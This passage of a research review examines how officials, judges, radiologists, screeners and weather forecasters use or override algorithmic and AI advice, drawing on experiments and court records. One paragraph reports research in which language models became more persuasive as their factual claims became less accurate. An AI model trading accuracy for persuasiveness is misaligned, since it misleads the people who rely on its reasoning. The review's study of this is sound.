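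| What people could do to the model's predictions | Chose the model, laboratory | Chose the model, online |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32% | 47% |
| Change 10 of the 20 | 73% | Not tested |
| Move each by up to 10 points | 76% | 71% |
| Move each by up to 5 points | Not tested | 71% |
| Move each by up to 2 points | Not tested | 68% |

The laboratory study had 288 participants and the online study had 816. Permission to change a prediction by two points was almost as attractive as permission to change it by ten, and people who had it used only 1.3 points on average. Participants who could change the predictions were also more accurate than those who could not, because more of them used the model. In a study of 818 people, those who could adjust the model were more satisfied, thought better of it and were more likely to choose an algorithm for their next predictions.

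People may want control over any imperfect forecast, whether it comes from an algorithm or a person. When Dietvorst and colleagues offered people forecasts from another participant with no expertise, they again preferred to be able to modify them. This weakens the idea that the preference comes from a special dislike of machines.

Limiting analysts to adjustments of two percentage points is an easy way for a ministry to make a tool acceptable, but it gives them very little discretion. If an AI forecaster puts the chance of a coup at 12%, they could say anything from 10% to 14%. An analyst who has just read a confidential cable about troop movements may need to say 60%. The limit prevents pointless changes to a good forecast, but it also blocks the rare corrections that justify having an analyst.

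One group in the laboratory study saw the model's prediction before making their own and could depart from it freely. Their predictions were about 8 points from the model's. People who had to choose between the model's predictions and their own made theirs without seeing the model's, and were almost 19 points away. Showing officials a forecast at the top of a file may therefore influence them more than inviting them to consult it, but the agency then doesn't learn what they would have estimated without it.

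### National security professionals

Logg and colleagues also recruited 70 people who worked in American national security, mostly government employees and contractors, and compared them with 301 members of the public. Both groups guessed the weight of the person in the photograph. They also estimated the probability that Tesla would deliver more than 80,000 electric vehicles in 2016, that a Western country would impose sanctions over a cyber attack that year, and that Britain would formally begin to leave the European Union before July 2017.

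The professionals relied on advice much less than the public did, by 0.6 standard deviations. The public gave more weight to advice labelled as an algorithm's, while the professionals discounted advice heavily whatever its label. The experiment is therefore better evidence that professionals trust their own judgment than that they dislike algorithms.

The public and the professionals forecast about equally well when the advice came from people, but the public did better when it came from an algorithm. Logg and colleagues conclude that the professionals were less accurate because they ignored the algorithm. That is probably true of these three questions, but the advice had poor Brier scores.

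| Event | Advice | Happened? | Brier score of the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla passes 80,000 | 20% | No | 0.04 |
| Sanctions over a cyber attack | 12% | Yes | 0.77 |
| Britain begins to leave the EU | 54% | Yes | 0.21 |
| Average | | | 0.34 |

Someone who copied the advice would have averaged 0.34, which is worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. Most of the error came from the sanctions, which were imposed on 29 December 2016. If they had come four days later, the advice would have averaged 0.09 and looked excellent. Three questions are too few to show whether professionals generally forecast less accurately when they discount such advice. The measurement of how much they discounted it is much sounder because it doesn't depend on the outcomes.

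Overconfidence is a likely cause of the discounting. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) analysed over 60,000 judgements about uncertain facts and events, made by about 2,000 national security officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. The officials were overwhelmingly overconfident and especially prone to false positives. People who are too confident in their own accuracy will underestimate how much they can learn from any adviser, human or machine. Two minutes of training significantly improved the officials' judgements, so overconfidence may be easier to correct than a settled hostility to algorithms. The study did not test whether the training made them take more advice.

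People's knowledge of AI also seems to affect how much they rely on it. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with help from either a human analyst or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to it. Those with a little more tended to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among the most experienced. The participants were members of the public, and people who learn about AI differ from others in many ways, so the study does not show that teaching officials about AI would have the same effect. It does suggest checking whether short introductory courses lead staff to over-rely on AI, because those who take one may end up in the group with only a little experience.

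### Radiologists who counted the same evidence twice

All these experiments gave people unfamiliar tasks, but *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) gave 227 professional radiologists something close to their normal work. The radiologists read chest X-rays from a sample of 324 past patients and estimated how likely each patient was to have various conditions. For some cases they saw only the X-ray, and for others they also saw an AI system's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, or both. Most of the conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers scored the answers against the average opinion of five experienced specialists.

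The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Given one patient with a condition and one without, it assigned the higher probability to the right patient 85% of the time. An ideal combination of its predictions with a radiologist's would have reached 88%.

Seeing the AI's predictions reduced the average gap between the radiologists' probabilities and the AI's by 18%, but it did not improve the radiologists' accuracy on average. They had useful information that the AI lacked, the clinical history, which reduced their average error by 4%.

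Average accuracy did not change because gains in some cases cancelled out losses in others. The AI's help improved accuracy when the AI predicted with high confidence that a condition was absent, and when the radiologist was unsure. It reduced accuracy when the AI's prediction was uncertain, and when the radiologist was already confident, usually correctly, that nothing was wrong. A person who used the extra information properly would never do worse on average for having it.

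Agarwal and colleagues find that two mistakes together best explain the results. The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own opinion. They also treated the prediction as independent evidence, although it was based on the same X-ray as their opinion.

An analyst can easily make the second mistake with an AI forecaster. Suppose coups follow 20% of crises of a certain kind, or odds of 1 to 4. A news report then appears that is four times as likely if a coup is coming as if one is not, which raises the odds to 1 to 1, or 50%. An analyst and an AI both read the report and estimate 50%. If the analyst then treats the AI's estimate as new evidence, they multiply the odds by four again and reach 80%. If they also distrust the AI and give its evidence half the usual weight, they multiply by two instead of four and reach 67%. The right answer is still 50%, because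 both estimates rest on the same report.

This example shows why urging officials to trust a tool more could backfire. Greater trust would move the analyst from 67% to 80%. Telling officials to consider what information the tool has that they lack would help more. But in the experiment, even participants who had studied fifty sample cases and passed a comprehension test did not learn to do this unprompted.

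The results are hard to attribute to hostility towards AI. Of the radiologists who answered a closing survey, only 16% thought the AI inaccurate and 13% thought it unlikely to help in practice. The scoring raises a more serious doubt, because if the five specialists made the same mistakes, a radiologist who moved towards a correct AI would seem to gain nothing. The main results held when the researchers built the standard in other ways, but these all relied on human opinion too.

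Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most cases should go either to the AI or to an unaided radiologist, and few to a radiologist who can see the AI's prediction. That arrangement is better suited to thousands of similar X-rays than to the few questions a foreign ministry has.

### Advice that fits what officials already think

The average weight people give to advice over many cases can also hide which advice they accept. For *‘Just like I thought’* (2023), researchers showed Dutch police officers recommendations from a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system. The officers trusted and followed recommendations that matched their professional intuition. Adding an explanation did not affect their trust.

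Trusting advice more when it agrees with you is partly sensible. Suppose an officer is right 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions, the system is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. When they agree, they are right 90% of the time. When they disagree, the system is right only 63% of the time, so the officer has good reason to be less sure but should still follow the system. An officer who follows it only when it agrees will make the same decisions as without it and still be right 70% of the time.

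The same habit is more harmful if the intuition is a prejudice. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) uses the term "selective adherence" for following advice because it fits a stereotype. The paper reports three Dutch experiments about schoolteachers that tested for this and for automation bias. Participants read a prediction of a teacher's performance and other evidence that contradicted it. Some learned that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert.

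In an experiment with 605 participants, and again in the later experiments, people followed the algorithm no more than the expert. The researchers count this as evidence against automation bias. The test is narrow, because it misses people who rely too much on the algorithm but also rely too much on the expert, wrongly following both despite contrary evidence.

The second experiment, with 904 participants, varied the teacher's ethnic background. People were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, and it made no significant difference whether an algorithm or a person had made the prediction. This pattern did not appear in the third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants. They took part soon after a national scandal in which the Dutch authorities wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud, partly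 on the basis of a discriminatory algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials alert to such bias. It is also possible that civil servants differ from the public regardless of the scandal, or that these participants guessed what the experiment was about.

An agency cannot count on human review to remove discrimination from a score, or on an unbiased score to correct its reviewers' bias. If caseworkers tend to accept warnings about one group and question them about another, their decisions will be unfair even if the score is unbiased.

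### Expertise, kind of task and attachment to one's own forecast

Among the explanations for the conflicting results, seeing errors and being able to make changes have the best support, because researchers randomly assigned people to those conditions. Researchers cannot assign professional experience this way, and the 70 security professionals differed from the public in age, sex and employer as well as experience. Many of them also did not often make forecasts at work. On average, they rated how often they did so at 3.7 on a scale from 1 to 7.

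Self-confidence may explain what looks like an effect of expertise. In one study in *Algorithm Aversion*, some people earned money for getting within 20 percentiles of the right answer and others only for getting within 5. Those with the easier target were less likely to choose the model. They were no less confident in the model but more confident in themselves. Professionals could respond the same way, since familiar work feels easier. If so, they would resist advice most on the questions they know best.

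Himmelstein and Budescu (2023), in *Preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice*, asked people to forecast world events. Participants said they preferred human advice on politics and algorithmic advice on economics, but these preferences did not predict whether or how they used the advice. A staff survey in which diplomats reject AI forecasts and economists welcome them would therefore be weak evidence of whether or how either group would use such forecasts.

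In Abbott's theory, a profession resists most when a rival's tool threatens its own work. In one comparison, people were more willing to bet on the model over a stranger's forecasts than over their own, which is consistent with this theory. Dietvorst and colleagues suggest that aversion may be stronger among people whom an algorithm threatens to replace. But their participants stood to lose only the right to make ten more predictions. A simpler explanation, which applies even when no job is in danger, is that people prefer their own opinions.

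### Experiments without careers

In the admissions study, a participant who chose the model could expect a bonus of $1.78, compared with $1.38 for relying on their own predictions. The security professionals competed for entries in a raffle for an iPad. These rewards give people a reason to be accurate, but the penalty for an error is the same whether they followed the model or ignored it.

Officials rarely face such even incentives, because one kind of error may bring them much more blame than the other. A one-off exercise with no manager, auditor or newspaper cannot measure the effect of that blame. An official who ignores an algorithm in an anonymous survey might follow it every day at work. Another might follow it in the survey but ignore it at work, because colleagues look down on people who need the software.

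The exercises are also short. Participants don't see a tool make a year of good forecasts and one embarrassing error, hear what happened to a colleague who overrode it, or learn how to enter facts so that it produces the score they want. The experimenter also normally shows them the advice, whereas many officials never open the tools their agency has bought. Researchers can learn more about these influences by studying what officials did in real cases.

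### Advice from language models

Most of these experiments used algorithms that gave only a number. An AI forecaster also gives reasons, and officials can argue with it. Experiments with such systems have mostly involved the public or doctors, so it is uncertain whether their results apply to officials and judges.

*AI-Augmented Predictions* (2025), by Schoenegger, Park and colleagues including Philip Tetlock, is the experiment closest to government forecasting. The researchers asked 991 people six forecasting questions and let them consult a language model. They had one version follow superforecasters' methods and told another to be overconfident and neglect base rates. A control group used a weaker model that gave no probabilities. Both stronger models made people's forecasts 24% to 28% more accurate than the control group's.

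People clearly used the advice, as the public did in *Algorithm appreciation*. More worryingly, the deliberately flawed assistant helped about as much as the good one. When the researchers left out one unusual question, the good assistant had a clearer lead, with an improvement of 41% compared with 29% for the flawed one. The flawed assistant may have known more than the participants did, in which case they were right to listen, but the result does not show that they could tell good reasoning from bad.

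Doctors behaved more like the radiologists. Goh and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 physicians difficult written cases. Those who could consult GPT-4 scored 76%, compared with 74% for those using only their usual references. GPT-4 working alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. Being able to ask GPT-4 questions and read its explanations did not, by itself, lead the doctors to make full use of its diagnostic ability.

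Reasons can also persuade people of things that are false. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models discuss political issues with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Models were more persuasive when their answers contained more factual claims, but the methods that made them most persuasive also tended to make those claims less accurate. An official who judges AI forecasts by how well argued they seem could therefore believe the wrong ones.

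A language model's reasons might still help with the radiologists' most damaging mistake. A probability of 50% does not show what evidence it is based on, but an AI forecaster can list the reports it read. An analyst who has already read all of them knows that the AI's agreement adds little, and one who finds an unfamiliar report can check it for new information. A ministry could test this cheaply by giving half its analysts only the forecast and the other half the forecast plus a list of its sources, with the ones they have already read marked, then comparing the two groups' Brier scores.

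## Judges and caseworkers: what records of risk-score use show

Courts and welfare agencies have used risk scores in real cases for decades, and their records show what officials do when a mistake could free a dangerous person or keep a harmless one in jail. The records rarely show what a judge would have decided without the score, so researchers compare similar cases that received different scores, or cases that received a score with similar ones that did not.

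### Kentucky and Virginia: use that faded

In 2011 Kentucky began requiring judges to consider a risk score when deciding whether an arrested person should wait for trial at home or in jail. According to research by the law professor Megan Stevenson, reported by The Intercept (2020), the share of people whom judges released without bail money rose by 13 percentage points in the following months, and by more among those with low or moderate scores. By the start of 2016, more than half of that increase had disappeared, which Stevenson described as judges "going back to their prior ways."

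The law also changed other parts of Kentucky's justice system, so the scores may not explain the whole rise. *Ghosting the Machine* describes a 2019 study by the economist Alex Albright, which found that judges set aside lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for similar white defendants.

Virginia introduced risk scores at sentencing in the early 2000s, partly to keep low-risk people convicted of non-violent felonies out of prison. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) compared people whose scores fell just on either side of a cutoff. These people were almost alike, but only those below the cutoff were recommended for an alternative to prison. Those just below it were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The scores influenced judges, although fewer than half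 of the people recommended for an alternative sentence received one.

As in Kentucky, judges appeared to use the scores less over time. The study found no robust evidence that the scores reduced reoffending, and its final version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024), found no detectable improvement in public safety or reduction in incarceration.

One reason is that judges were lenient with young defendants. Age is among the best predictors of reoffending, so young people tended to get high scores. But courts have long treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence, because they consider young people less to blame.

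| Change for young defendants relative to older ones | What happened | If judges had followed every recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of jail or prison | +4 percentage points | +15 percentage points |
| Length of sentence | +12% | +53% |

A sentence normally reflects blame as well as risk, and the score measured only risk, so judges who were lenient despite a high score were not necessarily predicting badly. Their leniency did, however, limit how much crime the tool could prevent. Stevenson and Doleac suspect that earlier researchers mistook some of this leniency for poor prediction.

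The score was also a weak predictor. It could sort many defendants into higher and lower risk, but even under ideal conditions such predictions explained less than 3% of the variation in reoffending. A Virginia judge who gradually stopped consulting it therefore lost little information.

Statewide averages for Virginia hide large differences between judges. *Judging Risk*, by Brandon Garrett and John Monahan, found that judges varied greatly in their use of risk assessment and were divided in their attitudes to it. Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that the scores changed racial disparities across the state. But in the courts that seemed to use the scores most, sentences for Black defendants rose relative to those for white defendants, partly because Black defendants had higher scores and partly because judges more often excused a high score when the defendant was white.

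### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) analysed a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. They believe it was the first to test a risk score on judges' real criminal cases. The tool was the Public Safety Assessment, which uses age and criminal history to score the risk that a person will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a violent one, and comes with a recommendation on bail. Court staff calculated the scores for every case but gave the judge a printout only when the case number was even.

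The preliminary data cover 1,891 people. The percentages below come from the trial's published counts. A signature bond is a promise to return to court that requires no payment.

| | No printout | Printout |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 943 | 948 |
| Signature bond, everyone | 74.8% | 74.4% |
| Signature bond, women | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Signature bond, men | 73.6% | 71.8% |
| Missed a court date | 29.3% | 29.7% |
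| Committed a new crime | 28.0% | 27.3% |

The printout barely changed the overall share of people who got a signature bond. The margin of error is about four percentage points either way, so a large overall effect is unlikely. Imai and colleagues found suggestive evidence that the assessment made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for high-risk men. The gap for women in the table has a margin of error of about eight points, so it could be due to chance.

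These results do not show that the judge rejected the scores. Even without the printout, the judge was harsher towards people with high scores, probably because the police affidavit and the lawyers supplied some of the same information. The judge also saw printouts in about half the cases and may have learned to guess the scores in the others, which would have shrunk the measured effect.

Judges might not have made better decisions by following the recommendations more closely. Imai and colleagues calculate that the recommendations may be unnecessarily severe unless a community considers new crimes and missed court dates very harmful. *Triage Score* (2026) uses a second randomised trial of the same assessment, in Utah, where the researchers could see all the information that judges had. That makes it easier to compare judges alone, judges with the score and the score alone.

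### Pennsylvania's "Additional Information"

Pennsylvania's legislature ordered a risk-score tool for sentencing in 2010, and the state's sentencing commission introduced one in July 2020. For *Ghosting the Machine*, Dasha Pruss interviewed 15 judges, as well as probation officers and commission staff, about the tool. Only two of the judges regularly consulted it, and neither could recall it affecting a decision. The commission's analysis also found no effect.

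By the time judges received the tool, it contained very little they could use. Pennsylvania's commission had heard more than 100 public testimonies, most of them hostile and many about racial bias, and it removed the most controversial parts, including the display of the risk score. Judges saw only a small box on a form, which read "Additional Information" if the person was at low or high risk and "NA" otherwise. "Additional Information" was meant to suggest ordering a background report, but the judges had settled habits about when to order these reports, and nearly half of them found the reports unhelpful. Porter's army engineers responded to critics by standardising their numbers, whereas the commission hid the score because its critics objected to the score itself.

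Many judges knew very little about the tool. One did not believe the county had such a tool and phoned a supervising judge during the interview. The commission had planned six months of training, but the pandemic disrupted it. Some judges had a good practical reason not to follow the suggestion to order a background report. The report can take 60 days or more, and a low-risk defendant might spend that time in jail waiting for a minor sentence.

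Professional pride also contributed to judges' resistance. One judge said they were "elected to be a judge, not a robot". Nine said that judges dislike being told what to do, though none of them thought this was true of themselves. Yet a slim majority supported using risk scores at some stage of the justice system. One self-described "cheerleader" for the scores just preferred the more detailed tool that the county's probation officers already used.

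Pruss approached 86 judges to interview these 15, and has taken part in campaigns against such technology. But judges who agreed to an interview probably knew more about the tool than most, so its use across the state may have been even lower.

### Overrides and the outcomes nobody sees

It is hard to tell from outcomes whether judges were right to depart from a score, because nobody knows how the people kept locked up would have behaved if released. The records therefore show a judge's mistaken releases but not the mistaken detentions. The 1970s parole study from Pennsylvania had the same problem.

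Jon Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) partly got around this problem using bail records from New York City. Cases there are assigned to judges more or less by chance, so lenient and strict judges see similar people. The researchers took the people lenient judges had released, whose outcomes were known, and had an algorithm choose the riskiest for detention until its overall detention rate matched that of stricter judges. They could then compare its results with those of the stricter judges. Stevenson and Doleac report that one of the study's simulations suggested an algorithm could cut crime by up to 24% without increasing the jail population. But in the simulation, the algorithm made the decisions, whereas in Kentucky and Virginia judges still made them.

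*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined 37,855 bail cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The judges had a risk score and could override its recommendation. They overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain. The release rate still fell by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where the recommendation changed from release to detention, which shows that the judges were paying attention to the tool.

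Not knowing how detained people would have behaved if released can leave such a comparison nearly uninformative. If the possibilities run from all of them behaving well to all of them behaving badly, the share of judges who did worse than the score could be anywhere from 0% to 98%. Angelova and colleagues narrowed this range by extending a trend across judges. Suppose a score would release everyone rated 4 or below. Among judges who release 80% of that group, 16% of the people released miss court or are arrested again. Among judges who release 90%, 18% do. Extending the line to 100% suggests a rate of 20% for the whole group, which is the score's result. The researchers can then compare it with the rate for a judge who releases the same number of people but chooses them differently. If that judge's rate is 22%, the judge chose worse than the score.

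By this method, the judges' overrides raised the share of released people who missed court or faced a new arrest by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Around 90% of the judges did worse than the score would have, and nearly 70% did worse than chance.

The other 10% of judges beat the score. Grove and Meehl knew of no study that tested whether professionals can tell a decisive fact from a distraction, and this result suggests that a minority can. The better judges overrode the score about as often as the others did, and for similar defendants, so they were apparently using information that the score lacked. In a survey, they gave more importance to mental health, drug use and financial resources, while the weaker judges gave more to demographic facts such as race. The weaker judges were also more likely to start detaining low-risk people after hearing a case in which someone else had allegedly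 committed a serious violent crime while on release.

A court cannot easily reserve overrides for its best judges, because most estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to show who they are. The better judges had about the same experience and similar politics to the others. The only notable difference was that far fewer of them had worked in law enforcement.

These judges usually decided from a written report before a hearing that lasted under five minutes, so they had few chances to learn anything the report left out. Judges who spend longer with defendants might override more successfully. By law, these judges could consider only the risk of misconduct, so it is reasonable to evaluate their decisions by that risk. The same method would be unfair to Virginia's sentencing judges, who were allowed to consider blame.

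Missing outcomes would be a smaller problem for an agency that forecasts public events. A foreign ministry will find out whether a coup happened whichever forecast it believed, although acting on the forecast could change the result.

### Child-welfare screeners who noticed a fault

Screeners on the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect the county should investigate, and an algorithm gives them a risk score for each. A technical fault made some of these scores wrong. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues studied the episode in 2020 and found that screeners were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it (summarised in Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026, *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*). Automation bias would have led them to follow wrong scores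 as readily as right ones.

The screeners probably did better than most of the bail judges because they heard what the caller said, which was separate from the county records the score used. The bail judges worked mostly from the same report that contained the score, much as the radiologists in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues looked at the same X-rays as the AI.

A later study of the hotline, by Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues, found that the screeners also reduced the racial gap in how often the county investigated reports. The gap between Black and white children was 9%, compared with the 20% that the algorithm alone would have produced. The smaller gap may well be fairer, but it does not prove that the screeners' decisions were more accurate, because the county may never learn that a child was in danger if it does not investigate the family.

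### Blame and elections

Hood's theory of blame avoidance implies that officials will follow a score more closely when ignoring it could get them into trouble. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found this pattern among bail judges in competitive partisan elections. Judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then returned to their usual behavior shortly afterwards. Misconduct by released defendants hardly changed, so the extra compliance did little for public safety. It may have helped the judges, since an opponent could easily exploit a crime by someone a judge had released against a written recommendation.

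Recommendations can also protect judges who make lenient decisions. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared bail cases with and without a recommendation. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. Albright thinks recommendations reduce judges' liability for mistakes.

Virginia's risk score for sex offenders may have had a similar effect. The state used it only to authorise longer sentences for high-risk offenders, yet sentences fell overall after it was introduced. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that low scores may have given judges political cover for leniency. Many of the judges they interviewed said that a judge faces worse consequences for releasing someone who reoffends than for jailing someone who would not have reoffended.

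Judges used the scores less over time in both Kentucky and Virginia. Kentucky's trial judges run for election and Virginia's legislature appoints its judges (American Constitution Society, 2018), so elections cannot be the main reason for the decline. Stevenson and Doleac doubt that risk scores can change policy unless judges face a meaningful penalty for departing from the recommendations. Judges may have followed the recommendations at first and then found that nothing happened when they stopped.

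Judges who have already made up their minds can also use a risk score for protection. In *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), judges in four large American criminal courts described how they used scores in pretrial hearings. They cited the scores selectively, to justify punitive decisions.

### Admissions officers and two equally good scores

Lee and colleagues ran an experiment outside the courts, at a selective American university that gave its admissions officers a score from 1 to 10 for each applicant. The researchers built two models using different years of past data. The models gave different scores to 73% of the 19,545 applicants, and a random draw determined which model's score the officers saw. Because the models were about equally accurate, the experiment avoided the ethical problem of knowingly giving some applicants a less accurate score.

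The models gave different scores to 14,305 applicants. The university admitted 4.4% of them when officers saw the higher score and 4.0% when they saw the lower one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Lee and colleagues conclude that decisions did not depend much on which score the officers saw, but they cannot rule out an effect of about one percentage point. An effect of that size would be substantial, since it would raise an applicant's chance of admission by roughly a quarter, from about 4% to 5%.

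Every applicant had a score, so the experiment does not show the tool's overall effect. The officers may have paid little attention to the scores or used them but discounted small differences. Either would have been sensible. The models predicted whom the university would admit from its past choices, without the recommendation letters that the officers could read. If an applicant scores 5 or 7 depending on which years of data a programmer used, an officer who disregards the difference protects the applicant from an arbitrary decision.

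### The fairness dispute over COMPAS

Officials may also resist a score because they think it is unfair. The best-known dispute is about COMPAS, a commercial risk score, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court's 2016 Loomis ruling allowed judges to consider. That year the news organisation ProPublica compared the scores of thousands of people in Broward County, Florida, with their arrests in the two years after they were scored, and concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe, which sold COMPAS, replied that the score was equally accurate for Black and white defendants.

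| Measure | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Had a higher-risk label, among those with no new arrest | 45% | 23% |
| Had a low-risk label, among those with a new arrest | 28% | 48% |
| Had a new arrest, among those with a higher-risk label | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica relied on the first two rows. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have been labelled higher risk. Northpointe's defence relied essentially on the third row, because a judge could take a higher-risk label to mean much the same thing for either group.

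Both sides had their figures right, because the two kinds of fairness conflict whenever one group has a higher rate of new arrests and prediction is imperfect. Suppose 50 out of 100 people in one group will be arrested again, and 20 out of 100 in another. In each group, a score labels 60% of the people who will be arrested again as high-risk, and 60% of the people with that label are arrested again. In the first group, 50 people get the label, 20 of them wrongly, which is 40% of the 50 who are not arrested again. In the second, 20 people get the label, 8 of them wrongly, which is 10% of the 80 who are not arrested again.

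The same arithmetic applies to a judge's predictions, so discarding the score does not remove the conflict. Critics have a stronger argument against using arrests as the outcome, because arrests partly reflect police behaviour, which may differ by race. This flaw affects every row of the table. Pennsylvania's commission responded by changing its tool to predict convictions instead of arrests.

Imai and colleagues note that most of the debate over COMPAS was about the score itself, not its effect on judges' decisions. Those decisions matter because judges in Kentucky and in some Virginia courts added to racial disparities when they departed from scores. A judge can reasonably refuse to use a score on grounds of fairness, but the court should then check that judge's decisions by the same measures of fairness.

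### Where discretion goes

Official records can miss much of how people use a tool. Sarah Brayne observed Los Angeles police officers who used predictive software, and Angèle Christin observed judges and prosecutors who used a pretrial risk score. *Ghosting the Machine* reports that people in both groups felt the technology could be used to monitor their performance and limit their discretion. Some were slow to use the tools, and others manipulated the data to make them useless. Resistance was strongest where the tool also gave managers more control over staff. Police officers have also interfered with the antennas on their patrol cars to stop managers from hearing their conversations.

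According to Lee and colleagues, Brayne and Christin concluded that the tools tended to move discretion to less visible and less accountable parts of the organisation. Bovens and Zouridis had earlier observed discretion passing to the people who wrote the software. In American courts, it often passes to the staff who prepare the file. Judges told Pruss that probation officers have enormous discretion over the background reports they write, which in one county include a recommended sentence. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, pretrial officers could recommend overriding the score before the judge saw the case. They did so in about 8% of cases, nearly always to recommend detention.

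Pennsylvania judges ignored the state's sentencing tool, perhaps because it gave nobody a new way to monitor them and so they had little to gain from sabotaging it.

### Kinds of non-use

Officials can fail to use a score as its designers intended in at least four ways, and each leaves different evidence.

| Kind | What the official does | Likely evidence | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring | Never looks at the score or gives it any weight | Decisions are the same with and without it | Pennsylvania judges |
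| Selective use | Follows or cites the score when it suits | Overrides mostly go one way, or depend on who the person is | Kentucky judges, and judges in the four large courts |
| Gaming inputs | Changes the facts that go into the score | Few overrides, but entries that do not match the original files | Officials who corrupted the data |
| Justified correction | Departs from a score that is wrong, lacks a key fact or ignores a legitimate aim | Better outcomes than the score's, or a consistent legal reason | Allegheny screeners, and Virginia judges who sentenced young people |

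An agency that tracks only its override rate cannot tell why officials overrode a score or whether they gamed the inputs. A screener who catches a software fault and a judge who reacts to recent news both count as overriding the score, while an official who games the inputs may never override it at all. Gaming is the hardest of these behaviours to measure, and most of the evidence for it comes from researchers who watched people at work. Where a cutoff triggers a recommendation, an unusual number of scores just on the favourable side of it would be a warning sign of gaming.

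An agency could separate the other kinds by asking officials to give a reason whenever they override the score and, in a random sample of cases, to record their own estimate before seeing it. If final decisions never move from those estimates towards the score, officials are probably ignoring it. If they move only when the score supports a harsher decision, officials are using it selectively. From the written reasons, the agency could identify overrides based on a fact missing from the score and check whether they turn out better than other overrides.

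## Weather services: a government profession that adopted machine forecasts

Since 1966, the US National Weather Service has scored its forecasters against the guidance they receive. Courts rarely keep the records needed to compare judges with the risk scores they are given. Weather Service forecasters are trained public employees who, like judges, take pride in their judgement. Yet they have worked with machine predictions for more than fifty years, including some that competed directly with their own.

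### From equations to a local forecast

Numerical weather prediction forecasts the weather by solving the equations that govern the atmosphere. A computer starts from current measurements of wind, pressure and temperature, calculates how they will change over a short interval, and repeats the calculation until it reaches the time being forecast. The results are too coarse for many local forecasts, and early models did not predict some things people want to know, such as the chance of a thunderstorm.

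Model Output Statistics, or MOS, fills these gaps with what University of Maryland lecture notes describe as essentially multiple linear regression. Statisticians compare past model runs with what local instruments later recorded, and fit an equation for each place:

local high temperature = a + b × model's temperature + c × model's humidity + …

If a lakeside town has usually been three degrees cooler on humid days than the model predicted, the fitted equation subtracts about three degrees from the model's forecast on such days. This is mechanical prediction of the kind Meehl studied, except that the facts about each case come from a physical model.

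MOS came from inside the profession. Dallavalle (2015) traces it to a laboratory that the weather service set up in 1964 to turn research into working methods. In January 1972, according to Dallavalle (2020), MOS rain probabilities replaced those that forecasters at the national centre had been making by judgement. The national forecasters had been writing guidance for local offices, but the local forecasters who wrote the public forecast kept their jobs and could still change the numbers, which now came from a computer.

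### How much the forecasters added

*Objective Interpretation of Numerical Weather Prediction Model Output* (Dallavalle and Dagostaro, 2004) compared local forecasts with the official guidance at 80 places in the United States from 1966 to 2004. Forecasters predicted daytime highs more accurately than the guidance throughout. Their lead on overnight lows was very small in the warm months and shrank over the years in the cold months. They were generally better at predicting rain too, but the guidance for two days ahead was more accurate in the winters of 2002–03 and 2003–04 and the summer of 2003.

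The guidance was also improving faster than the local forecasts. By 2004, local forecasts for the second day were as accurate as first-day forecasts had been about 20 years earlier. The guidance had made the same gain in about 10 years.

This record is an exception to the findings of the older formula studies. Dawes and colleagues reported that professionals who adjusted a formula's answer did worse than the formula alone, but weather forecasters adjusted the guidance every day and usually improved it. This was probably because they had newer information, such as radar and satellite images that showed where a model had started from the wrong conditions.

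Some of the forecasters' lead probably came from skill at picking the better machine forecast. The official guidance was whichever version the scoring software collected, which was not always the best available, and forecasters could consult others. When the software switched to a newer model in 2002, the guidance for 60 hours ahead became much more accurate. A program can do some of the forecasters' work of choosing between models by averaging them. Baars, Mass and Albright note in *Performance of National Weather Service Forecasts Versus Model Output Statistics* that an average of MOS from two or more models had done particularly well against people in forecasting contests.

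### Digital grids and the work forecasters kept

Two sociologists have studied weather forecasters at work. Fine's *Authors of the Storm* (2007), based on fieldwork at the Storm Prediction Center in Oklahoma and at other weather service offices, found that a local office's culture often shaped its forecasts as much as the weather did. For *Masters of Uncertainty* (2015), Daipha spent years in a north-eastern office that the book calls Neborough.

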